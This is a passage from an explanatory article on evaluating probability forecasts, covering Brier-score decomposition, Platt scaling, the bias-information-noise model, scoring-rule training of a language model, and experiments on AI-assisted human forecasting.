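Before that allowance, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median had 95% intervals that put them ahead of the market. Their Brier scores were better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017, respectively. ForecastBench's own basic models did far better when given the market price than without it, but they would have done better still by repeating that price unchanged.

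Neither the spring tournament report nor the July announcement splits its scores into calibration and discrimination, and neither do Good Judgment and Dominus, so it is unclear what kind of parity the AI systems have reached. The bots may match the professionals on both. They may discriminate better but predict "yes" too often, in which case a simple adjustment would put them ahead. Or they may be better calibrated but discriminate less well, in which case someone with time to investigate only a few risks should still ask the professionals which ones to choose.

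On ForecastBench's market questions, a forecaster who repeats the market price gets the market's calibration and discrimination without contributing anything, which makes both components harder to interpret. Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. High resolution on these questions could therefore come mostly from the market.

ForecastBench publishes its forecasts, so anyone could calculate the calibration and discrimination components of the Brier score. The superforecasters' components would be hard to estimate, though, because only 57 of the market questions they answered have resolved. With forecasts grouped into ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated set with the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.083 would show a calibration error of about 0.014 by chance, which is nearly as large as the superforecasters' whole advantage over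 the market.

### How the components differ between AI models

There is better evidence on how AI models differ from each other. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), language models with web access wrote 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and later looked up the answers. One question was whether the US drug regulator would approve a certain treatment for dry eyes by the end of the year. Five models made forecasts from research notes. Bosse and colleagues use "refinement" to mean Murphy's resolution, which they calculate with ten bins.

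| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score is 0.045 better than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, with 0.031 of the difference coming from higher resolution and 0.013 from lower calibration error. Stronger models were better on both components, but most of their advantage came from better discrimination. The exception is GPT-5 Mini, which was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but clearly worse at discrimination. With about 1,500 questions, chance adds only about 0.001 to each calibration error.

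All five models gave "yes" too high a probability on average, as the Metaculus bots had in 2024. Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. Calibration error can't be smaller than the square of this gap, so the gap accounts for at least 0.006 of each model's calibration error, which is almost half of Gemini 3 Pro's.

Bosse and colleagues also tested whether extra research would help. For a random 500 of the questions, they had a model break each one into three to five smaller questions, then research and forecast those. When Gemini 3 Pro was given the results, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Its calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but its resolution also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083. If these figures are right, the extra research improved calibration and slightly worsened discrimination.

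These figures deserve little weight. Without the smaller questions, the same model had a calibration error of 0.013 on the full set and 0.026 on the random 500, so the choice of questions alone can double the error. The paper gives intervals for the Brier scores but not for the components.

Older models appear to have a different fault. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve of them on Metaculus questions from 2024 and found them overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated up to about 70%, but its forecasts above that were much too high. A general tendency to predict "yes" would make high forecasts too high in this way. It would also make low forecasts too high, which looks like hedging.

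Lu's comparison with human experts is less useful because it sets the experts' median Brier score over questions, 0.0225, against the mean for OpenAI's o3 model, 0.1352. The paper concludes from these figures that the experts were far ahead. A forecast of 15% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0225, and the answer to most of these questions was no. The experts' mean was 0.1573, worse than o3's, although they answered fewer than half of the questions.

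### Platt scaling

A fixed rule can remove a tendency to predict "yes" too often, and can also correct hedging or over-extremity. The most common such rule is Platt scaling. It works with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 80% has odds of 4. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. Platt scaling turns a forecast p into an adjusted forecast p′ by

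logit p′ = a + b × logit p

The number a moves every forecast up or down. The number b moves forecasts away from 50% if it is greater than 1 and toward 50% if it is less than 1. Evaluators usually estimate both by logistic regression on questions with known outcomes. Psychologists use the same rule under the name "linear in log odds", and often write it as

p′ = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where γ is b and δ is e^a.

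Forecaster B needs a = 0 and b = 0.5. His 10% forecast has odds of 1/9, and halving the logit takes the square root of the odds, which gives 1/3, or a probability of 25%. Ben, the rain forecaster, mainly needs to lower his forecasts.

| Forecaster | a | b | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 10% → 25%, 90% → 75% |
| Ben | −1.47 | 0.85 | 30% → 10%, 90% → 60% |
| Metaculus bots, third quarter 2024 | −0.54 | 1 | 30% → 20% |
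| AIA Forecaster | 0 | 1.73 | 20% → 8%, 80% → 92% |

The third row applies one version of an adjustment that Metaculus suggested for the bots. The last row comes from *AIA Forecaster* by Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), who built a forecasting system at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news and forecast each question independently. A supervising agent then looks for points where they disagree, searches for evidence to settle them, and may revise the average forecast. The last step is Platt scaling. Alur and colleagues believe that language models hedge, giving perhaps 60% to an event that deserves 85%. They took their value of b, the square root of 3, from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to the benchmark.

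On 498 ForecastBench questions, letting the agents search the web improved the Brier score from 0.1230 to 0.1140, and Platt scaling improved it further to 0.1076. When Alur and colleagues estimated the adjustment from a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, so about 44% of the gain from Platt scaling disappeared. Isotonic regression, the more flexible method, did worse than Platt scaling. When it was estimated from the other set, its score was 0.1134, hardly better than with no adjustment.

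Metaculus (2026) measured a larger gain for its bots. On forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025, Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

The right adjustment depends on the forecaster. Changing 80% to 92% improves the expected Brier score only if events forecast at 80% happen more than about 86% of the time, because the true frequency must be closer to the new forecast than to the old one. The same rule would have made Lu's GPT-4.1 forecasts worse at the top of the scale. Where the rule helps, it may partly correct a tendency to predict "yes" as well as hedging, because if most events don't happen and most forecasts are below 50%, pushing forecasts away from 50% lowers most of them.

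### Why recalibration can't add discrimination

When b is positive, Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the entire gain in the Brier score comes from lower calibration error. Resolution may still change slightly if it is measured with fixed bins, because some forecasts move into a different bin. With a = 0, the rule raises a forecast of 60% whether or not the event is likely, so it makes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% worse. Alur and colleagues conclude that better evidence and reasoning are the main ways to improve a forecast.

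Recalibration probably wouldn't have eliminated the bots' deficit in 2025, and most of the remaining deficit would have been due to discrimination. Metaculus's examples of a head-to-head score of −8.9 work out to a Brier difference of 0.04 for events with a 50% chance and 0.018 for events with a 10% chance. At those rates, the gain of 0.016 that Metaculus reported from Platt scaling would equal about 4 to 8 points, while the bot team trailed by 14.8 points on yes-or-no questions in the second quarter. This estimate is rough, partly because the gain may have been different for the team's median forecast.

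Adjusting forecasts differently for different kinds of question can change their order. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, questions about whether it will carry out the plan within three months almost always resolve to no. Suppose a bot forecasts 30% on 100 questions of this kind and on 100 other questions, and 10 of the first group and 50 of the second resolve to yes. Overall, the bot looks perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.21. Applying the same adjustment to all 200 questions can't improve either score. Separate adjustments would change the forecasts to 10% and 50%, raising the AUC to 0.74 and the resolution from zero to 0.04, and lowering the Brier score to 0.17, which is better. As with the two islands, the gain comes only from knowing each group's base rate, and the AUC within each kind of question is still 0.5.

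### Recalibrating only one side

Recalibration can change whether an AI system or a human crowd scores better. Metaculus describes a system by Phan and colleagues that had a Brier score of 0.0999 on 177 past Metaculus questions, behind the human crowd's 0.0952. After Platt scaling, the system scored 0.0934 and appeared to be ahead, but nobody had adjusted the crowd's forecasts. The reversal shows that the system had some calibration error, but not that it discriminated better than the crowd.

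The crowd might have gained as much from the same treatment. When many people each have part of the evidence, the median of their forecasts is often too cautious, because no one person has enough evidence to justify an extreme forecast. In Alur and colleagues' comparison, for example, the superforecasters' median scored best with b = 1.72, almost exactly the value the AI system used.

When Alur and colleagues scaled only the AI's forecasts, the AIA Forecaster went from slightly behind the superforecasters' score of 0.1110 to slightly ahead of it. Unlike Phan and colleagues, they also scaled the human forecasts, and the AIA Forecaster stayed ahead even at the value of b that suited the superforecasters best. After both sets of forecasts receive the same kind of correction, any remaining difference should come mostly from discrimination. This result therefore suggests that the AIA Forecaster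 discriminated at least as well as the superforecasters on these questions.

The evidence for this is still weak. The difference between the AI system and the unadjusted superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The test also used past questions, so a search could return an article written after the event and make the system look better at discriminating than it is. Alur and colleagues estimate that this happened in about 1.65% of search results, and removing every suspicious response worsened the Brier score by only 0.0002. On a harder set of questions from active prediction markets, the system's Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111.

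Whether to recalibrate forecasts before comparing them depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing between two sources should score their forecasts as they will be delivered, including any adjustment the makers fixed in advance. To find out whether people or AI systems can better tell which events will happen, an evaluator should recalibrate both sets of forecasts in the same way or compare their AUCs.

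## Do better forecasts come from more information, less bias or less noise?

We may know that a forecaster discriminates poorly without knowing why. The Metaculus bot that misjudged Nvidia's value by more than $2 trillion was missing a fact. Another bot might have all the facts but give a different forecast on each run. Both would sort questions badly, but the first needs better research, while the second needs its forecasts averaged over several runs. Murphy's partition doesn't distinguish between these causes because it describes only the pattern of the errors.

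Satopää's lecture slides from the business school INSEAD, *Bias, Information, Noise*, use a game to show how one cause can worsen both components. In each round, a researcher flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The base rate is 25%. One forecaster sees the first flip before answering. She says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, which is the best anyone could do with that information.

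A second forecaster also sees the first flip, but he mistakes a flip of an unrelated coin for the second. He gives two heads a 100% chance if both flips he saw were heads and a 0% chance otherwise. Two heads actually come up half the time when he says 100% and a sixth of the time when he says 0%.

| What the forecaster sees | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
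| Nothing | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
| First flip | 0%, 50% | 0 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| First flip, but believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0%, 60% | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.130 |
| First flip and an unrelated flip | 0%, 100% | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.250 |

The unrelated flip is noise. It makes the second forecaster poorly calibrated, removes two thirds of his resolution, and gives him an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.83 for the first forecaster. He would have scored better by ignoring both coins and always saying 25%. Recalibrating his forecasts to 50% and 17% would improve his Brier score to 0.167, but he can only reach 0.125 by ignoring the unrelated coin. The forecaster who is wrong about the coin is biased, which hurts only her calibration.

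If an assistant told the second forecaster to ignore the unrelated coin, both of his components would improve, though he would know no more about the two flips that matter. An evaluator who saw only the components might conclude that the assistant had given the forecaster new information.

The same ambiguity arises with real forecasters. From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a research team based at the University of Pennsylvania, competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It randomly assigned some participants to a 45-minute tutorial on probability and some to teams that discussed the questions online. It also put the top 2% of each year's forecasters, the "superforecasters", into elite teams for the following year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues,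 2014) applied Murphy's partition to the first two years and found that training, teamwork and elite teams each improved both calibration and resolution. These results don't show whether the three methods work in the same way.

### How the BIN model works

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) proposes a statistical model, BIN, to determine whether better forecasts come from more information, less bias or less noise. In the model, relevant signals, past and future, push each event toward happening or not happening, and the event happens if they add up to more than zero. A forecaster sees some of the relevant signals (information), mixes in some irrelevant ones (noise), and may read them all as too favorable or too unfavorable to the event (bias).

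The model calls the sum of the relevant signals Z* and the forecaster's impression of it Z. Neither is observable. The model assumes that both follow normal distributions (bell curves), which is reasonable if each is the sum of many small, independent signals. It sets the variance of Z* to 1 and chooses its mean to match the base rate. Three parameters then describe the forecaster:

bias μ = mean of Z − mean of Z*

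information γ = covariance of Z and Z*

noise δ = variance of Z − γ

Bias is zero if the forecaster's impressions are right on average. Information runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. Noise is the variation in the impressions that remains after subtracting information, and it has no upper limit. In the coin game, a simpler version of this subtraction uses the probabilities directly. The confused forecaster's forecasts have a variance of 0.1875 and a covariance with the outcomes of 0.0625, so his noise is 0.125. The forecaster who saw only the first flip has the same covariance and no noise.

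The next step turns the impression into a probability:

forecast = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. For example, with an information value of 0.36, an impression of 0.4 becomes Φ(0.5), or 69%. This formula is right for someone without bias or noise, but the model assumes everyone uses it, because forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. The parameters could not be estimated without this assumption, since people who knew how noisy they were would hedge, and their forecasts would look exactly like those of noise-free people with less information.

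Satopää and colleagues give the amount of information that such a noise-free person would have:

γ² / (γ + δ)

This formula connects BIN to the split between calibration and discrimination. Hedging by a fixed rule doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so for a given base rate this number alone determines how well a forecaster discriminates. It rises with information and falls with noise, while calibration depends on bias and noise.

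To compare a treatment group with a control group, the analyst fits both groups' parameters together on the same questions and calculates each group's expected Brier score under the model. The difference between the scores is then divided among information, bias and noise. Because these interact, the share assigned to each depends on the order in which they are changed. Suppose the control group says 0% or 100% at random on questions with a 50% base rate, for a Brier score of 0.5, and the treatment group is always right, for a score of 0. Giving the control group perfect information first would not change its score, because the noise would still obscure the information, and removing the noise would then lower the score by the full 0.5. Removing the noise first would lower the score by 0.25, because everyone would then say 50%, and adding the information would lower it by the other 0.25. BIN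 averages over every possible order, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. In this example, it attributes 0.375 of the improvement to less noise and 0.125 to more information.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

Satopää and colleagues applied BIN to yes-or-no questions from all four years, using each person's forecast 30 days before the question resolved. They worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Such changes happened about 19% of the time. The last three columns show how much of the control group's expected Brier score each cause removed.

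| Comparison | Actual Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14, 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19, 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

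Noise reduction contributed the most every time. This was surprising because the project had designed the tutorial to correct biases such as neglect of base rates. Among individuals, training hardly changed the bias parameter (0.46 to 0.45) and left information (γ) at 0.34, but noise (δ) fell from 0.91 to 0.70. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the tutorial helped people turn vague hunches such as "very likely" into numbers more consistently. Lower noise also explains how training could improve resolution without teaching anyone about world affairs. The drop in noise alone raises γ²/(γ + δ) from 0.09 to 0.11.

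Superforecasters had more information than untrained individuals (γ = 0.60 against 0.32) and much less noise (δ = 0.28 against 1.02). Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe more to discipline than to unusually sharp reading of the news. That conclusion is about the Brier score, which noise worsens by hurting both calibration and discrimination. For discrimination alone, which is what matters when ranking risks, information contributes more than noise reduction. Discrimination, measured by γ²/(γ + δ), rises from 0.08 for untrained individuals to 0.41 for superforecasters. Averaged over the two orders in which the parameters can be changed, information accounts for about 58% of the rise and noise for about 42%.

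The superforecaster comparison is also not an experiment, because the project chose these people for their scores. Noisy forecasters rarely get consistently good scores, so the selection favored people with low noise. The superforecasters worked harder too. Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question in the second year, while members of regular teams made 1.6.

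In the 2021 paper, the share of the improvement that came from less noise varied, from nearly 90% when individuals were trained to less than half when trained people were put in teams. Commoncog's *Reduce Noise, Not Cognitive Biases*, a popular account of the research, repeats a rule of thumb from Satopää that about 50% of the improvement came from less noise, 25% from less bias and 25% from more information. In the paper, these round numbers describe how much of the control groups' error would disappear if forecasters became perfect in each respect.

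Less bias helped teams more when the outcome was a month or two away, and more information helped more as the date approached and news came in. In the last ten days or so, superforecasters briefly became more biased than regular teams because they gave change too low a probability. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to finish first. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% gets a slightly better Brier score nearly every time and a much worse one occasionally, which can be a good gamble if only first place matters.

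### What averaging does

Averaging several people's forecasts is the simplest way to reduce noise, since random errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used the tournament data to examine how averaging also affects bias and information, treating each way of combining forecasts as if it were a treatment group. For untrained individuals 30 days before the outcome, simple averaging improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 through lower noise but worsened it by about 0.02 through higher bias and lost information, for a net improvement of about 0.05.

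Averaging forecasts can bias the result toward 50% because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If the right forecast is 3%, random errors can raise it a lot but lower it only slightly, so the average ends up too high. Averaging can also lose information, because people may have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Together the evidence justifies 84%, but the average of their forecasts is still 70%.

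More complex methods avoided these losses. Converting the forecasts to the unbounded scale that BIN uses, averaging them and converting back improved them almost entirely by reducing noise. A Bayesian method designed to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from different evidence improved all three components, and about half of its gain came from reducing noise. Prediction markets also improved all three, and they increased information more than any other method that didn't need the forecasters' past records. With superforecasters, though, neither the Bayesian method nor the variants of averaging did significantly better than a simple average, probably because superforecasters already shared most of the available information.

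In the same paper, Satopää and colleagues also tested a combination of three modules: giving more weight to recent forecasts, giving more weight to better forecasters, and recalibrating the average with a fixed rule similar to Platt scaling. They found that recalibration accounted for most of the combination's gain in information. This result is harder to accept, because such a rule, like Platt scaling, can't improve discrimination.

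BIN's "information" is a covariance and, like the covariance in Yates's decomposition, it grows when forecasts become more extreme. Suppose a forecaster has an information value of 0.30 and no bias or noise, on questions with a 50% base rate. She then learns nothing new but doubles every forecast's distance from 50% on BIN's underlying scale, so that 70% becomes 85% and 30% becomes 15%. Her information parameter (γ) rises to 0.50 and her noise parameter (δ) rises from zero to 0.34. The combined measure, γ²/(γ + δ), stays at 0.30, as it should. A gain in BIN information is therefore good evidence of better discrimination only if noise has not risen with it.

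### Is the noise really noise?

In BIN, noise is any variation, whatever its cause, that is left over after accounting for information. Satopää and colleagues say they are interested in the effects of noise, not its exact causes. In everyday use, a noisy judge is an inconsistent one, such as a loan officer who approves an application on Monday and rejects the same one on Wednesday. His bank could discover this by giving him the same file twice, but the tournament researchers did not run that kind of test.

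The leftover variation includes some consistent errors. The stretched forecaster above would give the same forecasts if asked again, yet BIN assigns her a noise value of 0.34. Satopää and colleagues deliberately count overconfidence as noise and reserve "bias" for forecasts that are too high or too low overall, though many psychologists would call habitual overconfidence a bias. So the finding that training reduced noise and not bias may partly mean that training made people less overconfident, which was one of its original aims. Mellers and colleagues found that untrained forecasters were more overconfident than trained ones.

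In an online discussion of the Commoncog article, its writer objects more broadly that the three components are "statistical artefacts" and that the researchers assume their model is correct, then use it to infer things they can't observe. The writer would have liked to see the model predict something new, and gave the result a 75% chance of being right.

Some evidence supports the BIN model. It recovered the true parameters from simulated data, even when the simulations moderately violated its assumptions. Satopää and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which people predicted how computer programs would play a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Some participants saw about twice as many earlier rounds, some saw records with random errors, and some saw records in which the errors always changed cooperation to betrayal. BIN's estimates correctly reflected the added information,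 noise and bias.

But the model fits the tournament data imperfectly. Its estimated parameters imply Brier scores of about 0.25 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, whereas their actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. The difference between the groups is about right, but both predicted scores are too high by roughly 0.05, almost half that difference. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term might absorb some of the model's errors. The ranking of the three causes is plausible, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

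### One language model, five scoring rules

In August 2026, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the training study mentioned earlier, applied BIN to AI forecasters. The researchers started with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, and trained five versions on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026. The model read summaries of news from before a cutoff date and made eight separate attempts at each question. Training then made the attempts that scored better than their average more likely and the others less likely. The versions differed only in the score used for training, which was Brier, logarithmic or one of three others.

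All five scores are proper, but they differ in how strongly they reward one imperfect forecast over another. Suppose an event happens. On the Brier score, a forecast of 10% beats one of 1% by 0.17, and a forecast of 60% beats one of 40% by 0.20. On the logarithmic score, those advantages are 2.3 and 0.4. Training a model on the logarithmic score therefore discourages extreme mistakes much more strongly than training it on the Brier score does.

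The difference can be greater when training also rewards correct answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that when a model chooses an answer and states its confidence in it, adding a reward for correctness to the Brier score always favors the answer most likely to be right. Adding the same reward to the logarithmic score may not. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a model that honestly reports 60% confidence has an expected score of −0.07 points, while one that gives an absurd answer with 0% confidence scores 0.

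The forecasting models had no such extra reward. The researchers tested them on 965 held-out questions, 28.5% of which resolved yes, and collected five forecasts from each model on every question.

| Model | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Trained on the logarithmic score | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |

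The two trained models' Brier scores differ by only 0.0005, but the log-trained model is better calibrated and the Brier-trained model discriminates better. The models differ more in their BIN estimates, which are percentages of the untrained model's expected Brier score, as in the tournament results.

| Model | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Brier score | 5.75% | 3.70% | 0.44% | 9.9% |
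| Trained on the logarithmic score | 6.06% | 1.29% | 2.60% | 10.0% |

Both models improved mostly by correcting a bias. After that, the Brier-trained model mainly gained information, while the log-trained model mainly became less noisy. If these estimates are right, the better choice of model depends on how the forecasts will be used, even though the two performed almost equally well. The researchers suggest that a less noisy model suits someone who will act on a single forecast, while one with more information suits someone who wants to rank cases. Noise also matters less to anyone who can average several forecasts.

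The Brier-trained model's advantage in discrimination was probably luck, which makes the choice between it and the log-trained model less clear. The researchers trained each version three more times with different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. The average AUC was 0.7395 for both, and the log-trained models now had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average (0.043 against 0.066), although one of them had a calibration error of 0.063.

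The BIN contrast also appeared in the replication, with a probability above 99.9% that the Brier-trained models had more information and more noise than the log-trained models. The researchers present this as a robust difference that the ordinary scores miss. But the AUC was the same, and stretching forecasts toward 0 and 1 would raise both BIN estimates without changing it. Stretching would also fit the Brier-trained models' poorer calibration. These models may have no more information than the log-trained ones and simply give more extreme forecasts.

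One reason for caution is that the replication estimated the BIN components from averages of five forecasts but calculated AUC from single forecasts. In the original run, taking the median of five forecasts raised the Brier-trained model's AUC by 0.020 and the log-trained model's by 0.011, as would be expected if the Brier-trained model's forecasts contained more information but also more noise. The AUC of the replication's averaged forecasts would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

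Other differences between the models could explain their profiles. The Brier-trained model's responses were more than twice as long as the log-trained model's, at 1,089 tokens (words or parts of words) against 454. The two trained versions with the longest responses also had the two largest gains in information, so longer reasoning may have helped them regardless of the score used in training. The study used only one base model and one set of questions, and three of the five versions were trained only once. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, an AI forecasting company whose software produced the questions, and the other two, Satopää and Philip Tetlock, helped to develop BIN.

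Language models offer a more direct way to study noise. A researcher can give a model the same question many times and measure how much its forecasts vary, whereas people remember their earlier answers. For the model before training, taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1861 to 0.1788, about a third of the gain from training on the Brier score. AUC rose from 0.725 to 0.742, while expected calibration error barely changed, from 0.110 to 0.107. The variation between runs had therefore mainly hurt discrimination, and this evidence doesn't depend on BIN's assumptions.

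## Which component improves when people forecast or diagnose with AI help?

Taking the median of several runs improved a language model's discrimination and barely changed its calibration. People who consult an AI system might improve in the same way if its advice replaces some of their random guesswork. They might also learn new facts, or replace their own estimate with the AI's. Most experiments on AI help report an overall measure of error, so readers have to work out from the details which component changed.

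### A forecasting experiment with 991 people

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on AI-assisted forecasting, 991 online participants answered six questions in November 2023 about the end of that year. They estimated, for example, how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, how many commercial flights would operate on New Year's Eve, and what a dollar would cost in rubles.

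The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three chatbots. Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, without internet access. The researchers instructed one group's chatbot to forecast like a superforecaster, starting from base rates and stating its uncertainty, and the other group's to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group used an older, weaker OpenAI model that was instructed not to give forecasts. Participants had to send at least one message but could otherwise ignore the chatbot.

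The error on each question was the distance between the estimate and the true value, divided by the control group's standard deviation to put all six questions on the same scale.

| Group | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Superforecasting assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Overconfident assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly influenced this result. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many people gave something closer to Bitcoin's price. The median answer from users of the overconfident assistant was about 100,000 times as high as the other groups' medians, and happened to be nearer the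 truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a significant difference. But the researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data.

Every group worked with a chatbot, so the experiment can't rule out that all three chatbots made people's forecasts worse and the weak one worsened them most. Schoenegger and colleagues think this is unlikely.

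### How a bad assistant could help

When the researchers asked both assistants for direct estimates, the overconfident assistant did worse on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the superforecasting assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the overconfident assistant's users may have benefited from the conversation itself, because discussing numbers and uncertainty made them think harder.

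The medians suggest a simpler explanation, that the overconfident assistant prevented wild answers but made ordinary ones worse. A few wild answers can raise a group's average error a great deal but hardly affect its median. Without the Bitcoin question, the median-based error was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. The overconfident assistant therefore nearly doubled the median-based error, even though it lowered the average error by more than a quarter.

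The question about flights fits this account. Few people know even roughly how many commercial flights operate in a day, so any number of about the right size would have helped. The overconfident assistant's estimate was 46% too high, but its users had an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.39 in the control group. On the exchange rate question, where a rough figure is easier to get, the assistant's estimate was 70% too high and its users did worse than the control group (0.78 against 0.67).

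In the BIN model's terms, the overconfident assistant probably reduced noise and added bias. The superforecasting assistant improved both the average and the median, so it may also have supplied useful information. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, could produce much of either result, because people who all move toward similar numbers will differ less from one another. Comparing each person's estimate with the one in their chat would show how much they copied. A better experiment would give some people only the AI's number and others only its reasons.

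### Why six questions are too few

Calibration and discrimination, as defined for probability forecasts, don't apply to these six answers. An estimate of 100,000 flights can be too high or too low, but there is no observed frequency for it to match. The participants also gave probabilities for three other questions, such as whether Mike Johnson would stop being Speaker of the US House of Representatives by the end of the year. They answered these before the main task, as a test of skill, so the answers can't show what effect the assistants had.

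Suppose the study had instead asked for probabilities, such as the chance that more than 20,000 migrants would arrive, and three of the six events had happened. Each person's AUC would then depend on nine pairs of events. Putting one more pair in the wrong order would lower it by 0.11, and someone who ranked the events at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect AUC. Calibration would be no easier to measure with so few questions.

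More participants wouldn't solve the problem, because everyone's score depends on the same six outcomes. The overconfident assistant's direct estimates were too high on every question. If all six quantities had risen sharply that December, this assistant might have looked like the better forecaster.

### SAGE and its 398 questions

An older trial had many more questions. In 2019 IARPA, the agency behind the tournaments that produced the superforecasters, ran a competition to test whether statistical models could improve a crowd's forecasts. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes one entry, a system called SAGE. Over eight months its users forecast 398 questions, such as what gasoline would cost in Nairobi that November.

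SAGE randomly assigned 547 people to three versions of its website. One showed charts of past data, another added a statistical model's forecast from those data, and the third also let people adjust the model. Charts and model forecasts were available for 177 of the questions. A control group of 538 people used a separate website with neither.

SAGE's best combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065, on the scale from 0 to 2, against 0.3398 for the control group's best. Benjamin and colleagues don't report the components of these scores. However, applying SAGE's method of combining forecasts to the control group's own forecasts, with no machine forecasts, produced about 31% of SAGE's advantage. That method differed mainly in pushing the combined forecasts less far toward 0 and 1, so this part of the gain was probably better calibration.

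Adding the forecasts of SAGE's users brought the total to 97%, and adding the machine forecasts directly supplied the remaining 3%. It is hard to tell how much of the users' contribution came from seeing machine forecasts, because adding these users also doubled the size of the crowd, which might have helped anyway. In a separate comparison, combined forecasts from people who could see the models scored 6% better than those from people who could not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

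Individual users gained little. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the control group averaged −0.021, people who saw the charts 0.051, people who saw the model's forecasts 0.039, and people who could adjust the model 0.002. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the models helped only skilled forecasters, because the cutoff for the best quarter of scores was −0.537 among people who saw the model's forecasts and −0.486 in the control group. But scores also varied more among people who saw the forecasts, with a standard deviation of 1.14 against 0.96. If seeing the model made good forecasts better and bad ones worse, or just spread the scores out, the best quarter would improve without any benefit on average. Schoenegger and colleagues, using their short skill test, found no difference in benefit between more and less skilled people.

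Discrimination at least had room to improve. Across questions, the scores of SAGE's best model and the best human-only combination had a correlation of only 0.3, so the two tended to fail on different questions. The forecasts are public and cover enough questions to estimate the components, as Merkle and Hartman did for a similar tournament.

### A shifted threshold can look like better discrimination

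Medical studies often record a yes-or-no diagnosis, which also makes their results harder to interpret. A radiologist who finds more disease with AI help may have become better at telling sick patients from healthy ones, or she may just have become more willing to call an image suspicious. Signal detection theory, where the ROC curve originated, distinguishes between these two changes.

The theory assumes that each image leaves an impression of disease that can be weak or strong. Impressions are stronger on average for sick patients, but the two groups overlap. The radiologist diagnoses disease when the impression exceeds her threshold. In the simplest version, the impressions in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread. The distance between the centers of the two curves, in units of that spread, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures discrimination:

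d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

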